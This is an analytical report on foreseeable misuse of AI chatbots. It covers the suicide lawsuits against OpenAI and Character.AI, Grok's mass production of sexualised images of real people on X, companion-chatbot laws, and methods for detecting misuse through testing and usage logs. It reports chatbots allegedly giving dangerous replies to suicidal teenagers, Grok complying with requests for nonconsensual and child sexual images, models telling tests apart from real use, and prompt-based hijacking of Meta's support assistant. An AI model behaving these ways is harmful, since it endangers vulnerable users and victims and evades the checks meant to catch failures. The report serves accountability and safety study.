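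Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits were only part of the reason, since the company had also cut off some of its keenest users. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which the court still has to approve. The company says the service will continue but that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the buyer.

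### The five questions

The two products had quite different stated uses. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general assistant, allowed teenagers to use it with a parent's permission, and prohibited using it for self-harm. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed the model to let distressed users feel heard, so emotional conversation was part of the product even though the company didn't advertise ChatGPT as a confidant. Character Technologies was selling emotional conversation itself, and at the time it accepted American users from the age of 13.

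If Garcia's allegations are true, Sewell was using the app correctly. He talked to a character and became attached to it, and the app could hardly have worked as a companion without that. The app's failure to respond safely would then be a malfunction.

Adam's use changed over time. His homework questions were correct use, and talking about his grief probably was too. Asking for information about suicide was outside the stated use, but it was reasonably foreseeable misuse at most, not abnormal use, because OpenAI had other controls to try. If ChatGPT replied as the Raines allege, it also malfunctioned by OpenAI's own standards. Edelson PC maintains that ChatGPT worked exactly as designed, which would make the fault worse but would not shift it to the user.

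OpenAI had ample earlier evidence that suicidal people would use ChatGPT, but less evidence that its safeguards would weaken over months. Character Technologies had less evidence when Sewell joined, but in March 2023 a Belgian newspaper had reported that a man died by suicide after weeks of intense conversations with a character on another companion app, Chai. One report cannot establish how often this happens, but it was enough reason for a company about to offer companions to teenagers to consider the scenario.

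Both companies had controls available. Character Technologies could have restricted open-ended chat to adults from the start, though this would have slowed its growth somewhat. OpenAI could have checked ages more carefully, offered parental controls before September 2025, or limited how far a conversation about suicide could go. The 377 flagged messages matter most here because, if the figure is right, OpenAI's software had detected the danger but the response was inadequate. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's claim that the company already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

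Each of these controls has drawbacks. False alarms would frighten some parents and embarrass some teenagers, and a young person who expects an alert may stop talking to anyone. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That is reasonable, but a provider that doesn't call the police has many options besides continuing the conversation, such as handing the user to a trained person or alerting someone the user chose in advance.

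An analyst using the device method would have listed both scenarios. For ChatGPT, the use specification would have included teenagers, and a list of user states would have included people in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI had in effect listed the scenario itself when it wrote instructions for it. The slow change from using ChatGPT for homework to depending on it is less obvious, and a team that tested only single conversations could easily have missed it. For Character.AI, the analyst would only have had to consider a lonely 14-year-old using the product every day as advertised.

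### Knowing what one user plans

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

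The argument "we could not have known" is stronger here than it would be in Raine, where Adam allegedly told ChatGPT many times what he was thinking of doing. Someone who plans to attack others has good reason to hide it, and may ask questions that a student, a hunter or a novelist could also ask. If the gunman hid his plans this way, no control based on his messages would have worked without also blocking many innocent users. The argument is much weaker if he stated his plans openly.

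The argument also answers only the part of the claim about failing to warn. OpenAI could not warn the university about a plan it knew nothing of, but safe design, unlike a duty to warn, does not depend on knowledge of a particular person. OpenAI could predict that some users would want help with violence and test how its model responded to them.

Another shooting raises the question of individual knowledge more directly. In February 2026 an attacker killed and injured people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI had said in 2025 that a small team reviews threats to others and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. If the account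 was flagged as the families allege, the dispute will be about what the team concluded from the flag and whether that conclusion was reasonable.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The Raine case is still pending, and no trial appears to have started. A California court has combined it with similar suits in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which included 33 cases by the start of December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon, filed one of the newest suits. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib believes ChatGPT's philosophical discussions persuaded Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

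In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out important circumstances. That is fair, and it applies to OpenAI's own filings too. Thirty-three complaints are also very weak evidence of how often ChatGPT harms people, since lawyers choose which cases to bring.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls.

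*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The misuse defence does little against the first claim, because if a company tells parents that a product is safe for teenagers, that has to be true of the way teenagers actually use it. No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet.

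### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators have meanwhile written some of the missing controls into law. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human.

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish that protocol. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide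 Prevention that include how often they referred users to crisis services.

The two states define a companion differently. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, so a company could argue that it designed an assistant instead. California's covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for tools such as customer-service bots. A general assistant that remembers its users and answers them warmly could well fall under the California definition, even if its terms of service describe a different purpose. Its operator would then have to plan for suicidal users, regardless of whether confiding in the product is intended use or misuse.

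## Deliberate misuse at scale: Grok's edited images of real people

Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer were themselves at risk when they used a chatbot, but at the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began using one to harm other people. They had Grok, xAI's chatbot, turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. These users understood the product, and most people would instinctively blame them rather than the company. xAI also owned X, so the model supplier and the deployer belonged to the same group, and neither could claim that the other had withheld information from it.

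### How the requests spread

xAI integrated Grok into X in December 2024. Anyone can mention its account under a post, and it answers in the same thread. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot (2026). On 29 December, as The Independent reports, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

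In the nine days from 31 December, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Musk's post probably contributed to the increase, but the editing feature was only two days old, so their effects are hard to separate.

Much of this misuse took place in replies to other people's posts. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to somebody else's post. The sample includes requests for fact checks, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests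 for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. The Guardian reported that users also coached one another in public.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making such an image used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a single reply did all of this. If, for illustration, each step deterred half of the people who reached it, one person in sixteen would complete four steps, while one in two would complete a single step. The same number of ill-intentioned people would then produce eight times as many images. Public replies increase the number further because each image also advertises the feature.

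### Estimates of scale

Several groups tried to count the images, and each used a different sample and definition. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted Grok's output over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

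| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 of 4.6 million images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
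| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

The last three results come to roughly 200,000, 270,000 and 160,000 images a day. They agree fairly well, given that their definitions differed and every count relied at least partly on software or a researcher's judgement of what was sexual.

None of these counts measured consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photos or the requests. Some people were editing pictures of themselves. Three million is therefore an estimate of images, and the number of victims is unknown.

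The figures for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and from these estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the low end is horrifying. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The evidence does not fully support that wording, because the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum and the Center did not use a legal definition. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

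### Statements and restrictions

X's first response was to warn its users. Anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", a spokesperson said. The restrictions came later:

- On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. This greatly reduced the number of images, but non-subscribers could still edit photos elsewhere, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).
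- On 14 January, X said Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, paying or not. It also promised to block such images more widely in places where they are illegal, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains. Conger and colleagues reported about a week later that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private.
- By 19 March, xAI had limited image generation in the app and on the website to paying subscribers.

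Musk said on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Most of the images in researchers' counts from X showed people in swimwear or underwear, so his statement neither contradicted nor addressed their figures. Five days later, AI Forensics was still finding images from Grok's separate image tool that appeared to show minors, and reported them to French regulators.

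The safeguards on X had some effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), which followed up Bouchaud's work, put the share of such images below 10% by 13–14 January. The second restriction could not yet have had much effect, so X may have tightened its filters before announcing it, or the subscribers who remained may have made different requests.

Fontana and colleagues looked at public conversations from 19 February to 27 March, after both January restrictions. Out of 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, they confirmed 1,526, or about 3%, in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. A model flagged the candidates and one person checked them all. This limited how many people had to look at the material, but nobody checked that person's judgement. The 3% can't be compared with the earlier 53% or 65% to measure improvement,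 because this study used a narrower definition.

Later reports suggest the problem continued. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on xAI's platform.

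### Regulators and courts

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within about three weeks. Most of the slower proceedings elsewhere have not reached a decision.

Canada has gone furthest. On 11 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X Corp. and xAI had violated federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy. The companies accepted some of the recommendations, but Commissioner Philippe Dufresne considered the violation ongoing, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

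Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, so it applies more easily to Grok's public replies than to images that people make in private. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law and hopes to publish an update before the end of the year.

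The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The investigation was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports and that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok replies inside X's own threads, so calling it a separate service would be a weak argument for leaving it out. In France, prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk did not attend a hearing in April.

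In the United States, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers from Tennessee also sued in March. California's attorney general is investigating, and 35 state attorneys general have called on xAI to stop the images. No American court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable.

### The five questions

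xAI offered Grok's image tools for general creative use. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. But the company also advertised "Spicy Mode", and its owner publicly shared a bikini edit. He was the person in the picture, so consent was not an issue, but a user could easily have concluded that the company found this sort of thing funny.

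The users deliberately asked for these images and received them. When an image broke xAI's own policy, Grok also malfunctioned by failing to refuse the request. Whether the users' acts count as abnormal use depends on whether X still had reasonable controls available.

There was plenty of earlier evidence of this kind of misuse. Apps for undressing women in photographs had existed since 2019. In January 2024, fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 47 million views. Most importantly, the news site 404 Media reported in May 2025, more than seven months before the surge, that people were already using Grok in the same way, to undress women in public replies.

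X could have used controls at every level. It could have let Grok edit a photo only for the person who posted it, or sent edited images privately to the person who asked. These design controls don't depend on a filter recognising every kind of sexualised image. X could also have checked images before posting them and blocked accounts that made abusive requests. A warning would have done very little, because these users already knew what they were doing.

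The figures from Fontana and colleagues give some idea of how much blocking accounts could achieve. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. If X had blocked each user after one case, at most 839 cases would have occurred, a reduction of 45%. The real reduction would have been smaller, because some users would have opened new accounts and X would have missed some cases. Still, nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of all cases, and X could have blocked them without any advance in AI safety.

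The device method would have quickly identified this scenario, either by collecting known problems with similar products or by asking whose photograph a user might upload. But its use specification describes only the users and, for a medical device, the patients. The woman in the photograph is neither. She never accepted the terms and may not know that the tool exists. To adapt the method, a deployer should also list people who don't use its product but could be affected by it.

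### Safeguards on other image tools

When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it did not at first let users upload pictures with realistic faces. It lifted this restriction that September, after improving its filters. When it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it said it would not allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children at launch. Microsoft strengthened the safeguards on its Designer tool after the Taylor Swift images.

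These measures were far from perfect. A week before the surge on X, *WIRED* reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures, although both companies prohibited this. Vergnolle cites a lawsuit that accuses xAI of lacking "industry-standard guardrails". But nobody appears to have published comparable counts for the rival tools, so it is hard to say how much better their filters were.

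The interfaces differ more clearly. ChatGPT and Gemini normally return an image to the user, who then has to post it somewhere. Grok itself posted the image, often under the victim's own photograph. That design would have spread more abuse even if all three products had identical filters.

### What intent does and does not settle

If a deliberate and prohibited act always counted as abnormal use, X could have left these images out of its risk analysis. CEN and CENELEC's exclusion of bad faith comes close to allowing this. ISO has no such exclusion, so the behaviour was reasonably foreseeable misuse under its definition. The behaviour was also not abnormal use under the IEC's definition. X restricted the feature within about two weeks of the surge, which is strong evidence that at least some reasonable controls were available at launch.

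Some of the January measures may not have been practical earlier, and the cases that Fontana and colleagues found in March show that the measures did not stop everyone. X could stop someone who types a short request under a stranger's selfie and receives the image in public, though it could not reasonably stop someone who trains a separate model on a neighbour's photographs.

### Responsibility and the duty to plan

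X's warning to its users rested on the reasonable view that the person who makes an abusive image is responsible for it. Supporters can argue that we don't blame camera makers for voyeurs, that restricting a tool punishes the many people who use it decently, and that abusers would have gone elsewhere. The last point has some merit, since Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-generated sexual images on X goes much further than Grok.

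The comparison with cameras is weak, however, because Grok itself undressed people in images and published the results, which a camera does not do. The claim that abusers would have gone elsewhere is also hard to reconcile with the surge, which suggests that many people who had not bothered with a dedicated undressing app were willing to type a reply.

Punishing users is also slow. By March, the Irish police had 244 open investigations into images from Grok, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Each investigation began after somebody had made an image, and Grok could produce another in seconds.

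Blaming the user does not settle what the company should have planned for. A pharmacist is supposed to check prescriptions even though a person who forges one is guilty of forgery, and the check does not make the forger less guilty. A court dividing damages may have to weigh the user's fault against the company's, but a risk analysis does not, because its purpose is to prevent the harm. Samra (2026), a lawyer at Gowling WLG, similarly reads the Canadian finding as meaning that organisations may remain accountable when their AI systems enable foreseeable misuse, even though someone else commits the wrong.

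Lawmakers have since adopted this position for intimate images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The EU's new ban on systems that make such images applies the same position to providers, even when their users are also breaking the law.

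## What tests, usage logs and incident records can reveal

A company can plan for a misuse only if it has some way of discovering it. Before release, it can test the product and study incidents involving similar products. After release, it also has usage logs, which are much better evidence of what people do but come too late to protect the first users.

### What 15 people can show

Suppose a fraction p of users would run into a particular problem. The chance that one participant in a test avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n participants avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this to a test with 15 people, the minimum the FDA recommends for each group of users, and to one with 100.

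| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 people reveal it | Chance that 100 people reveal it | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.15% | 2% | 14% | About 2,000 |

Even if all 15 people do well, up to 18% of users could still have trouble, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

The last row uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a chatbot gave a dangerous reply to one in ten of these people, 0.015% of users would be affected, and a test would need about 20,000 participants to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. In a product with ten million weekly users, 1,500 people would get such a reply each week. Serious chatbot harms are often this rare because they usually require a vulnerable user, a risky question and a bad reply together.

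The formula holds only if participants are independent, random draws from the people who will use the product. Fifteen students from one college don't meet this condition because they have similar ages, habits and ways of writing, so the fifteenth student adds much less information than the first. If a problem affects only people with dementia, a test that includes none of them can't find it, however many other people take part. The problem must also be able to occur during the test, and the observers must be able to recognise it. For example, a one-hour test can't show how a teenager is affected by confiding in a chatbot for six months.

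### Creating the rare situation

Testers can play the part of a rare user instead of waiting for one to appear. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 model failed 9% of the company's difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. At that rate, 32 such conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A deployer should therefore list dangerous situations before it starts testing, so that it can run a small number of tests on them instead of a thousand on routine requests.

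Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a product fail, can find problems that no ordinary participant would reach in an afternoon. It shows that a failure is possible but gives little indication of how often it will happen, since the testers choose the hardest cases they can think of. It also can't show by itself that a misuse is foreseeable. If an expert needs three days and a specially written program to get a recipe chatbot to describe a poison, the failure is real, but the deployer still needs some evidence that ordinary people would try anything similar.

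A good test result can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A deployer can reduce this problem by making its tests look like ordinary use, with the real system prompt, typos, and some conversations that go off topic.

### Simulated users

Testing with thousands of people is expensive, so many developers now have a language model play the user. This lets them run many conversations cheaply, but the simulated users behave differently from people.

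Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks with an AI agent, then had 31 user simulators do the same. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for how closely it matched people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers but up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

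The simulators were too easy to deal with. They gave all the necessary details at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote very few short ones. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more human, its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

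These differences matter for misuse because many of the errors a deployer needs to find are omissions. Tests with simulated patients who volunteer every symptom can't show what happens when a real patient leaves out the most important one. In the Oxford-led medical trial, Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients varied too little. They ran ten simulated patients for each of 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 of those combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, so ten simulated users of this kind should count as little more than one in the formula.

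Training a simulator on real conversations may help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of real chat logs, writes more realistic messages than models that are only told to act as users. But UserLM scored only 62.0 in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It may imitate users' wording well and still be bad at sticking to a role.

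Automated marking can also be inaccurate. The benchmark in the customer-service study passes an agent if the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 33% of these passes to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the failures to be successes. A deployer that simulates its users and marks the results automatically could therefore be wrong about both the users and the results.

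Zhou and colleagues did not study misuse, and they warn that their results may not extend to medical or open-ended social conversations. Their advice still seems sensible for a deployer. They suggest running simulators widely, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold. Simulated users can also help a team try hundreds of wordings of a request it has already identified as dangerous, because this requires variety more than realism.

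### Large studies of usage logs

After release, a company can look at what people ask its product. The largest published study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), is a collaboration between OpenAI and academic economists. They drew a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product and used language models to sort the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them. The data run to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT.

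Most ChatGPT use was mundane. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and the share of non-work use rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. National Review reported that about 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching and 4.2% concerned programming. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

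Even 1.9% is about 340 million messages a week, out of more than 18 billion. A small share of messages can also come from a large share of users. Health, fitness, beauty and self-care together made up about 6% of messages, but by OpenAI's later count roughly a quarter of weekly users asked about health care. The number of people is usually more informative for a risk analysis, because someone who asks one question about chest pain can come to as much harm as someone who asks fifty.

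Anthropic described a different method, called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then gives each group a title. To protect privacy, the system discards groups with too few users, and analysts see only what remains. Since nobody has to choose the categories in advance, Clio can reveal uses the company never thought of, which makes it well suited to finding off-purpose requests. However, a rare and dangerous use may be in one of the discarded groups.

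Anthropic used this approach and reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, such as requests for personal advice, counselling or companionship. In January 2026 it published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations, checking for signs that Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, so a deployer that reviews only conversations rated thumbs-down will miss some of the worst cases.

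### What automated classification misses

In their study of ChatGPT use, Chatterji and colleagues left out users who said they were under 18, accounts that OpenAI had banned, conversations that users had deleted, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they remove many of the teenagers and deliberate abusers whom a misuse analysis has to cover. The study is therefore weak evidence about misuse, though it is good evidence of what most adults do with ChatGPT.

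Rare categories are also hard to measure. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users in a suicidal crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) are in crisis, the classifier finds 135 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 other people, so only 12% of its alarms are correct. The number of alarms would be more than seven times the number of users in crisis. The company could correct for these errors only if it had measured the error rates well.

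Usage logs don't show what people do outside the product. A log can show that someone asked about replacing table salt, but not what he bought. If a novelist and a person in danger type the same words, a company can't tell them apart from those words alone. A classifier that labels one message at a time can also miss a gradual change, such as homework help that turns into dependence over several months. To detect this, a company has to follow the same account over time, which intrudes further on the user's privacy.

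### What a small deployer can do with its own logs

A company with a few thousand users needs a lawful way to read their conversations, though it doesn't need a system like Clio. In the EU, chat logs are normally personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The deployer needs a legal basis for using them, must tell users how it uses them, and may keep only what it needs for as long as it needs it. Using information about health or sexuality usually requires explicit consent or another specific exception. The regulation still covers logs with the names deleted if someone could work out who wrote them. American rules vary by state, but federal law generally requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone under 13.

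A recipe service could automatically remove names and contact details from its conversations and draw 300 at random each month. One trained person could sort them by what the user wanted and how much they relied on the reply, then keep only the counts. If none of the 300 is about feeding a baby, such conversations probably make up less than 1% of that month's total.

A random sample shows how common a use is, but it will seldom contain the rare and serious ones. The service should search for those separately, for example by looking for words such as "pregnant" or "swallowed", unusually long conversations, and requests that users reworded after a refusal. The results are a poor measure of how common these uses are, but they provide real situations for the next round of tests and count as earlier evidence if the same thing happens again.

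### What 9,001 incidents can and can't show

A deployer that hasn't launched yet has no logs of its own and must rely partly on records of other companies' failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They mainly asked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what happened with the company's filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after it.

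They used Claude models to code the incidents and checked a sample against a human coder. In the part of the coding on misuse, which follows the AI Act, the coder states the purpose for which the provider offered the system, then decides whether the use that led to harm was within that purpose, was misuse, or is unclear. For misuse, the coder also records whether it was by a deployer (in the Act's sense), a user or a third party such as a fraudster. The classification doesn't depend on whether the system worked properly. A hiring tool that makes a biased decision is still being used within its purpose, and an image generator that works perfectly can be the means of misuse.

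The instructions then tell coders not to judge whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because that is "a legal question". This is reasonable for a study that relies on news articles, which seldom describe what a company knew or how it advertised its product. But it leaves out whether a similar misuse of a similar product was already on record when the harm began, a factual question that researchers could answer. A lawyer would still have to decide the legal significance of the answer.

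"Similar" would have to be defined fairly narrowly. Allmendinger and colleagues sort harms into 24 types, and one, lack of capability or robustness, covers both a car that crashes and a factory robot that performs poorly. With categories this broad, nearly every incident has a precedent, so nearly everything would count as foreseeable.

The paper does not report how many incidents the coders labelled as misuse. The closest figure is for the category "malicious actors and misuse", which accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match with filings. Much of the difference arises because nearly half of the incidents in this category name no company as the provider or deployer. The category covers people who set out to do harm, such as scammers and propagandists, while a patient who trusts a chatbot too much would go under "overreliance and unsafe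 use". The databases therefore don't provide an estimate of how many incidents involve foreseeable misuse, and the 43% figure should not be read as one.

Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of harm that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their filings. SEC filings exist to inform investors, so a company may leave out a harm that is too small to affect its finances. The omissions are therefore weaker evidence of concealment than they seem, but anyone who relies on companies' filings to learn about earlier misuse will miss most of it.

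One of the incidents also shows how little a general warning reveals about what a company foresaw. In January 2026, Meta told investors in a filing that its AI work exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". In April, hackers began using simple text prompts to get Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. The accounts they took over included the former Obama White House account. The filing covered this type of risk, but it does not show that anyone at Meta had thought of this scenario. Anyone listing the assistant's tasks would have thought of it quickly, since fraudsters have long tried the same trick on human support staff.

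Incident databases also depend on press coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. They can show that a misuse has happened but not how often, because they don't record how many people used each product safely. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date on the record, the median delay between them was 117 days. A deployer that launched during that delay could have searched every database and found no record of the harm.

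### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Collecting this evidence costs money, and a company may not like what it finds. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that the people best able to predict harm from AI currently have the least incentive to do so.

The argument starts from the courts' expectation that people think ahead about the consequences of their actions, which works because people are fairly good at predicting each other. AI systems fail in ways that people don't, but sound so human that users trust them as they would a person, so ordinary users can't foresee the failures. The companies that make the systems could learn much more about these failures through testing, but competition and secrecy discourage them from investigating thoroughly or publishing the results.

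Rane proposes changing the incentives through legal presumptions. Courts would presume that AI is less predictable than a person, and that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm people. A company could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of how its system behaves, independent tests, data that others can check, and a review before anyone uses a tested model for a new purpose.

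The evidence supports part of this. Only the company can count how many of its users are in crisis, and OpenAI published its 0.15% estimate in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. In September, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded details of testing, monitoring and safeguards from seven chatbot developers, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* describes. The timing fits Rane's account but doesn't prove that outside pressure produced the estimate. A company's own records can also be used against it. The Raines rely on messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged, and usage data can count against a company under the European Commission's draft guidelines. Still, a company gains little by avoiding such evidence if the legal test is what it should have foreseen.

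OpenAI and Anthropic have published some analyses of how their systems could go wrong, contrary to Rane's claim that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish none. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described tests for advice on self-harm, and both companies have published studies of their usage logs. One of Rane's own examples, in which Claude stocked an office vending machine with metal cubes, comes from research that Anthropic published. A fairer criticism is that companies choose what to publish and outsiders usually can't check it.

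The paradox also applies more to unpredictable AI behaviour than to predictable human behaviour. Outsiders with no special access found the problems with Pak'nSave's recipe bot and the Kumma bear, and journalists reported the misuse of Grok months before the surge. The deployers could have run the same checks at little expense, so a lack of information is a poor excuse for missing these problems. That excuse is more reasonable for a small deployer that didn't know how its supplier's model behaves after hundreds of messages.

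Companies in the incident study had already disclosed the relevant type of risk for 58% of incidents in which they had provided the AI system, but for 24% of those in which they had only deployed it. The companies that knew more about the technology thus warned investors more often, in documents where a misleading statement can lead to liability. This is some support for Rane's view that companies will share what they know if the law gives them a reason to.

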